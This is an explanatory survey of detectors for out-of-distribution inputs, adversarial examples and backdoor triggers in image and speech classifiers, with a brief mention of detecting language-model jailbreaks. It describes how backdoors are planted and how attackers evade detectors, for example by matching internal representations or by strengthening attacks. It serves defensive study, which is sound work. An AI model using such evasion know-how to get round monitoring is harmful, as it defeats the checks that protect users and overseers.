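Kernel density treats all directions alike, but representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance relative to the usual spread in each direction.

Suppose that representations have only two coordinates, and that those of clean inputs have a mean of $(0,0)$, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. To get the squared Mahalanobis distance, divide each squared coordinate by its variance and add the results:

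$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

The point $(2,0)$ is one standard deviation from the mean, like many clean inputs. The point $(0,2)$ is four standard deviations away, which is very rare for clean inputs if they are normally distributed.

With correlated coordinates, the general formula uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$d^2(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu)$$

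If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the squared distance is 1.1 for the point $(1,1)$ and 10 for the point $(1,-1)$. Each coordinate is unremarkable by itself at both points, but at $(1,-1)$ two quantities that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this distance as a single score for both problems in their title. They said that they knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both. From the training data they compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix that all the classes share. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

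$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

A very negative $M(x)$ means that the input is far from every class. Softmax probabilities don't show this. An image of a cow that is slightly closer to "stop" than to the other 42 signs can get a high probability for "stop", even though it is far from all of them.

The formula suits representations that follow a normal distribution within each class, with the same covariance in every class. Lee and colleagues point out that such data would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so the representations in a softmax classifier might be normal too. This isn't conclusive, since other distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities. They found some support for it in practice, as picking the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own answer.

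They made two additions. Before scoring an input, they shift its pixels slightly in the direction that raises $M$, which they found widens the gap between clean and OOD inputs. They also compute $M$ at several layers and take a weighted sum. Here are the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs:

| Score | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC |
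|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| With shifted pixels | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both additions | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The distance alone improves detection only modestly, and most of the gain comes from the additions. But Lee and colleagues chose the size of the shift and the weights of the layers using examples of what they wanted to detect. For the OOD results, they used 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as in the test. For the adversarial results, they trained the weights on adversarial examples.

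Lee and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack, one of the strongest at the time, compared with 0.82 for LID. When they trained the detector's weights only on a single-step attack, the AUROC was still 0.94. Against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary, training only on the single-step attack reduced the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.78.

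They also tried tuning the detector on examples from the single-step attack instead of OOD examples, which a defender often won't have. This is the closest they came to one detector for both problems. In 13 of the 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, the detection rate changed by less than five percentage points. In the other five it fell by between 20 and 50 points. For example, with a CIFAR-100 classifier, the detection rate on a set of scene photographs fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. So the same score can be used for both problems, but a detector tuned for one may do badly on the other.

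The formula can also miss triggers because it uses the distance to the nearest class and ignores the label the model has given. At a layer where the stop sign with the Post-it still sits among the clean stop signs, $M$ is high and the input looks normal. To detect the mismatch between the representation and the label, a detector must measure the distance to the predicted class, as kernel density does.

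A covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate. With 512 coordinates it has 131,328 distinct entries, which is manageable with a whole training set but a serious problem with a few hundred reference inputs. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses much the same method as in 2018, but deals with this problem by adding shrinkage, a standard correction that makes the matrix safe to invert. The paper calls the Mahalanobis distance a standard score for OOD and adversarial detection, and applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. The reference data include both harmless and openly harmful prompts, all unmanipulated, because the detector is meant to detect manipulation rather than dangerous subjects. Jailbreaks produced by the paper's own attack had distances well separated from those of the reference prompts, and the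 detector also worked well on other types of jailbreak.

### Gram matrices

Lee and colleagues save computation by averaging each channel of a layer. A channel is a grid of activations that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image. Averaging discards the positions. Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. If both channels have activations of $(1,1,0,0)$, the two patterns occur at the same positions. If the second channel has $(0,0,1,1)$ instead, they occur at different positions, but each channel still averages 0.5.

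A Gram matrix keeps this information. Let $F$ be the table of activations at one layer, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. Then

$$G = F F^\top$$

and the entry $G_{ij}$ is the sum, over all positions, of the activation of channel $i$ times the activation of channel $j$. For the two channels above, it is 2 when the patterns coincide and 0 when they don't. Other researchers had used Gram matrices to describe the texture and style of images. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used them to detect OOD inputs, and added higher orders:

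$$G^{p} = \left(F^{p} (F^{p})^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the powers and roots apply to each number separately. Higher orders give more weight to strong activations. For example, the ordinary Gram entry for two channels is 4 whether both have an activation of 2 at a single position or an activation of 1 at four positions. At order 2, the entry is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Sastry and Oore record the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images of each class. The detector compares a new input with the ranges for its predicted class. If an entry ranged from 10 to 20 in training, a value of 15 adds nothing to the score, a value of 25 adds 0.25 because it is 25% above the maximum, and a value of 8 adds 0.2 because it is 20% below the minimum. The detector adds up these deviations over all entries and orders, divides each layer's total by its average on held-out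 clean images, and sums over the layers. It flags an image classified as a dog if the network's internal activity is unlike its activity for training images of dogs.

This method needs no OOD examples, yet it compares well with methods tuned on them. Across 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, Sastry and Oore report the best detection rate in 15, a rough tie in six, and second place in three. Their score does badly when the two datasets are alike, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain small photographs of everyday things. They also found that early layers were much more informative than late ones. Early layers respond mainly to edges and textures, so the detector may be relying heavily on the general look of a dataset.

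Ma, Li and colleagues had found the opposite for adversarial examples. In their CIFAR-10 network, LID separated these from normal inputs only in the late layers. That makes sense, because an adversarial example looks almost the same as its original, and their representations have to diverge somewhere in the network for it to get the wrong label. But the choice of score also matters. Lee and colleagues, who used a different one, often got better results from earlier layers, even for adversarial examples.

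### Beatrix: Gram matrices for triggers

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned the Gram score into a trigger detector in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. They focused mainly on input-specific (or dynamic) triggers, where the pattern made for one image doesn't work on another. They reasoned that a triggered stop sign and a clean speed limit sign come from different populations, even though the model gives both the same label. In that sense, a triggered input is OOD relative to its predicted class.

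Beatrix does not use an OOD detector unchanged, because a defender against backdoors has few supposedly clean images, and some may contain an invisible trigger that a person checking them would miss. One such image is enough to spoil a range based on the smallest and largest values. Suppose the reference values for some entry are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40, and the 40 comes from a triggered image. The range is then 10 to 40, and a triggered input with a value of 30 passes. Beatrix instead uses the median, which is 12, and the median distance from it, which is 1. It allows ten times that distance on either side, so the range is 2 to 22 and the triggered input falls outside it.

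Ma, Wang and colleagues gave the detector 30 images per class. It still worked when up to five of the 30 were triggered, and it tolerated them much better than Sastry and Oore's detector did. Sastry and Oore had used orders up to 10, but Ma, Wang and colleagues found that orders above 4 added almost nothing.

The advantage over methods that compare averages follows from a short calculation. Let $v$ be a representation with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$. The expected value of its Gram matrix is

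$$E[v v^\top] = \mu\mu^\top + S$$

Clean and triggered inputs can therefore have different Gram matrices if their representations have the same mean but different covariances. An earlier trigger detector, SCAn, assumes normal distributions with different means and the same covariance, and Ma, Wang and colleagues show that it amounts to a weighted Mahalanobis distance. The weight depends on how many triggered inputs have already arrived, so SCAn needs about 50 of them to be reliable. Its assumptions also fit dynamic triggers badly, because about 60% of the features that Ma, Wang and colleagues tested did not follow a normal distribution.

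The main test used 4,000 images per dataset, half of them with dynamic triggers. Beatrix detected 99.8% of the triggered images on traffic signs and 99.0% on CIFAR-10, while STRIP detected 23.0% and 20.9%. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of Beatrix's alarms were correct, which implies a false positive rate of nearly 5%. That share is high partly because half the images were triggered. If one image in 1,000 were triggered, the same detector would raise about 48 false alarms for each trigger it caught. On traffic signs, the implied false positive rate is only about 0.2%. Beatrix did worse on text. When the trigger was a whole generated sentence at the end of a comment, it detected 75.2% of triggered comments at a 5% false positive rate.

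By 2025, Fu and colleagues had reported that SCAn and Beatrix are ineffective when a dynamic trigger works only on images from one source class. They cite the paper that introduced the detector TED for this claim.

### Following an input through the layers

Fu and colleagues attribute this failure to looking at a single layer. In the early layers, the representation of a triggered or adversarial stop sign resembles those of other stop signs, because the images look alike. By the last layer, it has to produce the label "speed limit". The shift from one class to the other can be sudden or gradual, and the defender can't know in advance at which layer it will happen, but doesn't need to if the detector records the representation at every layer.

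A simple way to compare an input's internal representations with normal ones is to find the nearest reference input at each layer and note its class. For a clean speed limit sign, the nearest class may vary in the first layers but should soon settle on "speed limit". For the stop sign with the Post-it, it might be "stop" in most layers and switch to "speed limit" near the end.

NIC, a detector designed for adversarial examples, uses classifiers instead of neighbours. According to Fu and colleagues, classifiers inside the network predict a label from each intermediate layer, and NIC checks these labels for inconsistencies.

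TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics), which its designers built for triggers, keeps more detail than the nearest class. *TED-LaST* (2025), which presents a modified version, describes the original. At layer $l$, TED sorts the reference inputs by their distance from the new input and finds the rank $K_l(x)$ of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. The ranks at all $N$ layers form a vector:

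$$\text{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \dots, K_N(x)]$$

With invented numbers for a network of five layers, two inputs that both get the label "speed limit" might look like this:

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speed limit sign | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop sign with the Post-it | 60 | 52 | 41 | 18 | 1 |

At layer 3, 40 reference inputs from other classes are closer to the triggered image than any speed limit sign is. At layer 5 the two inputs are indistinguishable. TED trains an outlier detector on the vectors of clean inputs and flags any vector that is too different from them. Ranks can be compared between layers, while raw distances may be ten times larger at one layer than at the next.

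Ranks still depend on distances, and in spaces with very many dimensions the nearest and furthest points tend to be almost equally far away. Small differences then decide the order, and an input nowhere near the clean speed limit signs can still have one as its nearest neighbour. According to *TED++* (2025), this is why the rank test fails on some of the more difficult backdoors.

NIC and TED were each designed for a single kind of unwanted input, but the reasoning behind them applies equally to adversarial examples and triggers. The cow, however, doesn't begin as one kind of sign and end as another, so its path won't necessarily switch between classes. The path might still be odd, with no class close to it at any layer. Ordinary mistakes can also look suspicious. If the clean model misreads a dirty stop sign as a speed limit sign, the input's path may look much like that of a triggered input.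 Such a false positive does little harm, since the model's answer was wrong anyway.

TED needs the predicted label, so it can't start until the model has classified the input. Fu and colleagues avoid this by treating the sequence of representations as a signal over time and learning what clean signals look like without using labels.

### Why triggered inputs usually stand apart, and why they need not

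Whichever score they use, these detectors all rely on clean and triggered inputs having distinguishable internal representations, a property called latent separability. Ordinary poisoning tends to produce it. For example, the *BadNets* network can learn its backdoor by keeping what it has learned about stop signs and adding a few neurons that respond to the yellow square and override the rest. The representation of a triggered stop sign then contains the features of both a stop sign and the trigger, while the representation of a clean speed limit sign contains neither.

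Training doesn't remove the difference, because it rewards only the right label. The last layer computes the logits as $W\phi(x) + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b$ a list of constants. With 512 features and 43 classes, the representation can change in at least 469 independent directions without affecting any logit. A triggered stop sign can differ from clean speed limit signs in all of these directions and still get the same class probabilities.

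Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirm that the separability assumption holds for a diverse set of published poisoning attacks, but also show that it can fail. Making the representations of triggered and clean inputs more similar doesn't always break it. The BadEncoder attack trains an image model to give triggered images representations similar to those of clean images from the target class. Ma, Wang and colleagues still detected at least 99.8% of the triggered images in two such models, at a 1% false positive rate.

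However, a backdoor is defined only by what the model outputs, not by its internal representations. Suppose an attacker gives a triggered stop sign $\mu(x)$ the same representation at some layer as a clean speed limit sign $x'$, so that $\phi(\mu(x)) = \phi(x')$. Any score computed from that layer and the predicted label is then the same for both, including those based on kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices, so a better formula for the same layer wouldn't help. Khaddaj and colleagues describe defences of this type as variants of outlier detection, which can't work if the triggered input isn't an outlier.

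Following the input through the layers makes this harder for the attacker, because the two images are different to begin with. Even the stop sign on a wet street might be caught this way, though no input-only test can single it out, because its representation resembles a stop sign's in the early layers and a speed limit sign's in the late ones. The attacker can respond by making the switch happen as early as possible. In the first layers, the nearest neighbours of clean images often belong to the wrong class too, so a switch there would look fairly normal.

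## Detectors that disturb the input or the model and watch the prediction

If an attacker has given a triggered stop sign the same representation in some layer as a clean speed limit sign, no score computed from that layer can distinguish them. But the two photographs still have different pixels, so the model may respond differently when a defender alters them. Several detectors use this by altering the input or the model's weights, running the model again, and measuring how much the prediction changes. Many need only the model's output, so a defender can use them on a model that runs on another company's servers.

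Among these detectors, those built for adversarial examples raise an alarm when the prediction changes too easily, while most of those built for triggers raise one when it hardly changes.

### Feature squeezing

An attacker who adds a faint pattern to a stop sign needs fine control over the pixels. Each colour channel of an ordinary image has 256 possible levels, far more than a classifier needs to read a sign. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) argues that such unnecessarily large input spaces give attackers many opportunities, and proposes a detector that limits those opportunities. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes two kinds of squeezer in the detector. One reduces the number of colour levels. The other smooths the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, so that a lone pixel with a value of 200 among pixels of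 about 50 becomes roughly 50.

The detector runs the model on the original and the squeezed image and compares the two lists of class probabilities. If the altered stop sign gets 0.9 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "stop", and the squeezed version gets 0.2 and 0.8, the absolute differences add up to 1.4, out of a possible 2. For a clean sign that goes from 0.97 and 0.03 to 0.95 and 0.05, they add up to 0.04, so a threshold easily separates the two cases.

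*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.8% on handwritten digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. No single squeezer worked well against every attack, so the detector combines several. *Feature Squeezing* claims these results only for attackers who don't know about the detector.

### ODIN

ODIN, a detector for OOD inputs, also alters the pixels, but does so to make the model more confident in its original prediction. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced it as an improvement on maximum softmax probability. Only one of ODIN's two steps disturbs the input.

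The other step is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$S_T(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature can help, as in this example of a clean input with logits of 10, 6 and 0 and an OOD input with logits of 5, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ their scores are 0.982 and 0.987, so the OOD input looks slightly more normal. At $T = 10$ the scores are 0.49 and 0.45, so the clean input correctly looks more normal. The score at $T = 1$ depends almost entirely on the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. At a high temperature, it depends mainly on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others, which is 7 for the clean input and 5 for the OOD one.

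Next, ODIN shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\right)$$

The scores of clean images tend to rise more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between them. The detector flags the image if $S_T(\tilde{x})$ is still below a threshold, so it uses the score after the disturbance, not the change in score. Lee and colleagues later made a similar shift before computing their Mahalanobis score.

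The disturbance is probably the less important step. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that temperature scaling generally improves the separation more. The size of the disturbance is also hard to choose. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that the original method tried 21 values on a half-and-half mixture of clean and OOD images, and repeated the search for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. A defender who doesn't know which OOD inputs will appear can't do this, so *Generalized ODIN* proposes a search that needs no OOD images.

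### STRIP

A trigger usually has to work on any image the attacker adds it to. Gao and colleagues built STRIP on the idea that this reliability can be used to detect the trigger. If the yellow Post-it turns every stop sign into a speed limit sign, it will probably still do so when another picture covers half the scene.

STRIP blends the input with $N$ clean images drawn at random, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. Let $p_{n,i}$ be the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$. The score is the average entropy of the predictions, in bits:

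$$H(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( -\sum_{i} p_{n,i} \log_2 p_{n,i} \right)$$

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. With ten classes, it is highest, at $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, when every class has a probability of 0.1. If a blend of a clean image gets 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes and zero for the rest, its entropy is 1.49 bits. If a blend of a triggered image gets 0.999 for the target class and the other nine share the remaining 0.001 equally, its entropy is about 0.015 bits. STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy across blends is below the threshold.

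Clean inputs score well below the maximum in practice, averaging about 1 bit on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 bits on handwritten digits. The formula partly explains this, because it averages the entropy of each blend and doesn't measure whether the blends get the same label. For example, the model might label one blend of a clean 8 as a 5, another as a 3 and another as a 0, each with a probability of 0.99. The labels would vary as Gao and colleagues expect for a clean image, but the average entropy would be only 0.11 bits.

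The entropy gap between clean and triggered images can still be large. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was below 0.00000001. When the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image, the same two values were 0.0035 and 0.0024, so the ranges nearly overlapped.

### Brightening the image and amplifying the weights

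*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the predicted label. It makes five copies of an image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11, capping values at the maximum, and counts how many copies keep the original label. An image that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8, and a high score suggests a trigger. In a backdoored model, average confidence in the original label fell for clean images as they got brighter but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. In a clean model, confidence fell for both, so the difference comes from the backdoor and not from the trigger's appearance.

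Guo and colleagues support this with a theorem that treats the network as a simple kernel regression. They prove that a triggered image keeps the target label when brightened, as the number of triggered training images approaches the number of clean ones. Few attackers would poison half of a training set, so the support for lower poisoning rates has to come from the experiments.

Those experiments included WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, and ISSBA, which hides a different pattern in each image. On CIFAR-10, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.99 for an ordinary patch, but was no better than chance for WaNet (0.48) and ISSBA (0.50). SCALE-UP scored 0.97 for the patch, 0.92 for WaNet and 0.95 for ISSBA, without any reference data.

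*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a limitation of brightening. Black and white pixels stay the same whatever the multiplier, so a clean image made mostly of such pixels keeps its label and causes a false alarm. A white square used as a trigger may also vanish when the background around it turns white. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged between 19% and 29% of clean images from most classes, and between 54% and 94% from the attacker's target class. Its AUROC for WaNet was only 0.67, so its performance seems to depend a lot on how the backdoored model was trained.

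Their own detector alters the model instead. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which bring activations to a standard mean and spread, multiply them by a learned number $\gamma$, and add another learned number $\beta$:

$$b = \gamma \, \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Multiplying both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large, and unlike a pixel value, this output has no upper limit. The defender amplifies the last such layer, then the last two, and so on, until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. The detector uses that model and the next four, each with one more amplified layer. It averages the probabilities that these five models give to the original model's predicted label, and flags the input if the average is above 0.9.

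Hou and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that large enough activations push any input into the attacker's target class. A triggered input is already assigned to that class, so its label doesn't change. By the same reasoning, clean images that belong to the target class should also keep their label and cause false alarms. With a simple patch trigger, the detector flagged only 0.2% of these images. The amplified models tend to move them into classes that are harder to learn, which Hou and colleagues call unexpected. But with WaNet, the detector flagged 69% of clean images from the target class. The overall AUROC for WaNet was still 0.98, because nine images in ten came from other classes.

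Amplifying only late layers also leaves the detector vulnerable to the attacker described at the start of this section. If two images have the same representation just before the first amplified layer, every amplified model will produce the same output for both.

### Why the sign reverses

Adversarial examples usually lie just across the boundary between two classes, so a small disturbance can push them back. Triggered inputs usually lie much further from the boundary, and clean inputs lie somewhere in between.

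The strength of the disturbance also matters. In an invented example, a defender makes 20 altered copies of each image and counts how many keep the original label.

| Input | Copies that keep the label, mild disturbance | Copies that keep the label, strong disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | 6 | 4 |
| Clean input | 19 | 8 |
| Triggered input | 20 | 20 |

Under the mild disturbance, a detector that flags any image with 12 or fewer stable copies catches the adversarial example and passes the triggered input, which looks even more normal than the clean one. Under the strong disturbance, a detector that flags 15 or more catches the triggered input and passes the adversarial example. Changing either threshold won't help, because the two kinds of input lie on opposite sides of the clean ones. A score could have an AUROC of 1 for triggered inputs, ranking every one as more suspicious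 than every clean input, and an AUROC of 0 for adversarial examples.

A defender who wants to catch both triggered inputs and adversarial examples would do better to run two tests at different strengths than to flag both ends of the scale in one test. Clean and triggered inputs score almost the same under the mild disturbance, and clean inputs and adversarial examples score close together under the strong one.

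OOD inputs don't have a clear place in this table. OOD images respond less to ODIN's shift, but that shift is chosen to raise the model's confidence, so we can't infer from this whether an image of a cow labelled "stop" would keep that label under random noise.

### Adversarial-example detectors applied to triggers

To test how the two problems relate, Jin and colleagues applied four detectors designed for adversarial examples to backdoor triggers, changing the detectors only where necessary.

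Model mutation was the only detector that had to be changed to detect triggers. It adds random noise to the weights of the network's last layers to produce 100 slightly different models, then counts how many give the input a new label. With a small amount of noise, a high count indicates an adversarial example. Detecting triggers takes more noise, with roughly twice the spread on digits and traffic signs, which is enough to change the labels of most clean inputs. The test is then reversed, so that a low count is suspicious. To check for both, a defender runs the test with the small noise first and, if it raises no alarm, with the large noise.

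The detector often doesn't need all 100 models, because it uses a sequential test. Suppose that label changes occur in 20% of mutated models if the input is clean and 40% if it is adversarial, and that 6 of the first 10 models change the label. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

$$\frac{0.2^6 \times 0.8^4}{0.4^6 \times 0.6^4} \approx 0.05$$

This result is about 20 times less likely for a clean input, so a defender who accepts error rates of 5% can stop there and flag the input.

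The other three detectors kept the same direction for both problems. Two of them, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measure how an input's representation lies relative to those of clean inputs. The third, activation space, works much like NIC and checks whether the label predicted from each layer changes between layers in a way that is rare for clean inputs.

For the main experiment, Jin and colleagues used *BadNets*-style attacks on three kinds of image. The trigger was a small white square on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on traffic signs (GTSRB). On PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, they tried both a coloured square and a watermark spread across the face. The triggers worked at least 97% of the time. All the adversarial examples came from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the defender had 1,000 clean images. The AUROCs were:

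| Images and trigger | Unwanted input | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | Adversarial | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| | Triggered | 0.927 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| GTSRB, square | Adversarial | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.907 |
| | Triggered | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| PubFig, square | Adversarial | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
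| | Triggered | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.877 |
| PubFig, watermark | Adversarial | 0.849 | 0.945 | 0.780 | 0.851 |
| | Triggered | 0.808 | 0.957 | 0.709 | 0.759 |

In 10 of the 16 comparisons, the detector did better on triggers than on the adversarial examples it was designed for. Kernel density improved the most. On traffic signs, its AUROC was 0.795 for adversarial examples and 0.993 for triggers, which is consistent with triggered inputs lying further from clean ones. The watermark trigger was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.709. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the trigger covering the whole image.

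Model mutation, the only one of the four detectors that disturbs the input or the model, did worse on triggers in three of the four rows. Some triggered inputs were close enough to the decision boundary that the large mutation changed their labels as well. It was also slow, taking 246 milliseconds per image on traffic signs, compared with 1.6 for the classification itself and 3.4 for kernel density.

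Jin and colleagues also tried feature squeezing, which flags an input if simplifying it changes the model's prediction a lot. It failed on triggers because the median filter left the square visible and the model's confidence barely changed. This is expected for a solid trigger, since a three-by-three median filter removes only the four corners of a white four-by-four square on a dark background.

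Replacing the noise on the weights with dropout, which switches off random neurons, gave more mixed results. Dropout separated triggered from clean faces but not triggered from clean digits. The digit network is small and only a few of its neurons carry the backdoor, so dropout can stop the white square from working as a trigger even when noise on the weights does not.

The main experiment used simple triggers and one adversarial attack. A smaller follow-up added universal adversarial perturbations, input-specific triggers and a hidden-trigger attack. LID had an AUROC of at least 0.87 in all nine tests, while model mutation's AUROC ranged from 0.66 (for input-specific triggers on faces) to 0.99. Jin and colleagues chose the amounts of noise by experiment for each dataset, which is easier for someone who already has examples of both attacks. They left testing against attackers who know about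 the detectors to future work.

### Adversarial examples that keep their label and triggers that lose it

An adversarial example can lie well inside the wrong class, where it will keep its label under a mild disturbance. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of standard attacks readily got past the combined feature-squeezing detector, with very little visible change to the images. If the attacker makes the attack too strong, the image might become as stable as a triggered one, and a test for excessive stability could catch it. The attacker is therefore safest when the image is about as stable as a clean input.

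Triggers can also be less stable than expected. The simplest way to weaken one is to poison fewer training images. When Guo and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of CIFAR-10, the trigger worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.8 for all triggered images, and above 0.95 for those that changed the model's answer. The triggered images it missed were therefore mostly ones where the trigger had failed, so missing them did little to help the attacker.

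Source-specific triggers are a bigger problem, because blending can stop them from working even though they succeed nearly every time the attacker uses them. The attacker trains the model to respond to the trigger only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 model in which the trigger turned seven classes into "horse" with a success rate of 98.2%, but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. If STRIP blends a triggered cat with a ship, the model may no longer recognise enough of the cat to activate the backdoor, so the prediction becomes uncertain, as it would for a clean image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed on average, but Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective here unless the defender has some triggered images to compare.

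Triggers in sound recordings can also be fragile. An attacker can train a speaker-recognition model to respond to the echo of a particular room or an emotional tone of voice instead of a beep, and mixing in another person's speech may destroy such a trigger. *STEP*, published in 2026, therefore combines two tests. One mixes the recording with random clean speech at three volumes, five times each, and treats the recording as suspicious if its label survives too often. The other applies 11 mild distortions, such as noise, filtering, a change of speed or a different room echo, and treats a changed label as suspicious because clean speech should keep its label. For each test, a separate model learns what is normal from clean recordings alone. The detector then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech.

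These are the AUROCs for three of the seven attacks in the main experiment:

| Trigger | Mixing only | Distortion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.998 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| Room echo | 0.581 | 0.940 | 0.957 |

The fixed tone fails both tests. It survives another voice, but mild distortion often removes it. Whether a trigger counts as stable therefore depends on both the trigger and the disturbance. Across all seven attacks, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.98 and needed 26 extra runs of the model per recording. The tests did not include a trigger designed to evade the detector.

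The same experiments show that a disturbance can transfer badly from one kind of data to another. SCALE-UP, adapted to change the recording's volume, had an AUROC of 0.50 for every attack. The speech model adjusts each recording to a standard volume before classifying it, which cancels the disturbance. On another speech model without that adjustment, the AUROC was above 0.98.

TeCo, an image detector that corrupts the input in various ways and compares the predictions, scored triggered recordings as less suspicious than clean ones in six of the seven attacks. Its AUROC for the room echo was 0.05, which reversing the score would raise to 0.95. But reversing it would also lower the AUROC for the seventh attack, an ultrasonic tone, from 0.85 to 0.15. A defender with only clean recordings cannot tell whether to reverse the score.

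## Why detectors of adversarial examples failed against informed attackers

Most of the detection rates so far come from tests in which the attacker didn't account for the detector. Real attackers may well know about it, because researchers publish their detectors and sometimes the code. An informed attacker can keep searching until they find an altered stop sign that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.

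Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured how much an attacker's knowledge of the detector matters. They attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any, using up to three levels of knowledge for each. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

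None of the ten detectors withstood the attacker with perfect knowledge. Six did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the attacker with no knowledge, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had.

### What the ten detectors assumed

Three of the detectors used a second neural network, on the assumption that adversarial examples share features that a network can learn to recognise. One added an "adversarial" class to the classifier, one trained a separate network on the images, and one attached a network to the classifier's inner layers. The first two caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade them, but on CIFAR-10 they had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of altered ones. The third caught 99% of images from simple attacks but only 81% from a stronger attack, with a false positive rate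 of 28%. All three failed against attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, which isn't surprising, since the detector is also a neural network and can be fooled in the same way.

Another three detectors used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns. The first patterns account for most of the variation between training images and the last for almost none. One detector assumed that the last patterns are unusually strong in adversarial examples. This was true for handwritten digits, but only because the dataset centers each digit, which leaves the border pixels nearly always zero, and a typical attack puts faint values there. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

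The second detector in this group classified digits using only the first few patterns, so that an attacker couldn't exploit the rest. With 25 patterns, the attacker had to alter images nearly three times as much as with all 784. But this design required a simple type of network, which even with the defence was easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network without one. The third detector applied the analysis to the classifier's inner layers in several stages and rejected an image if any stage did. Against the stronger attack, it wrongly rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

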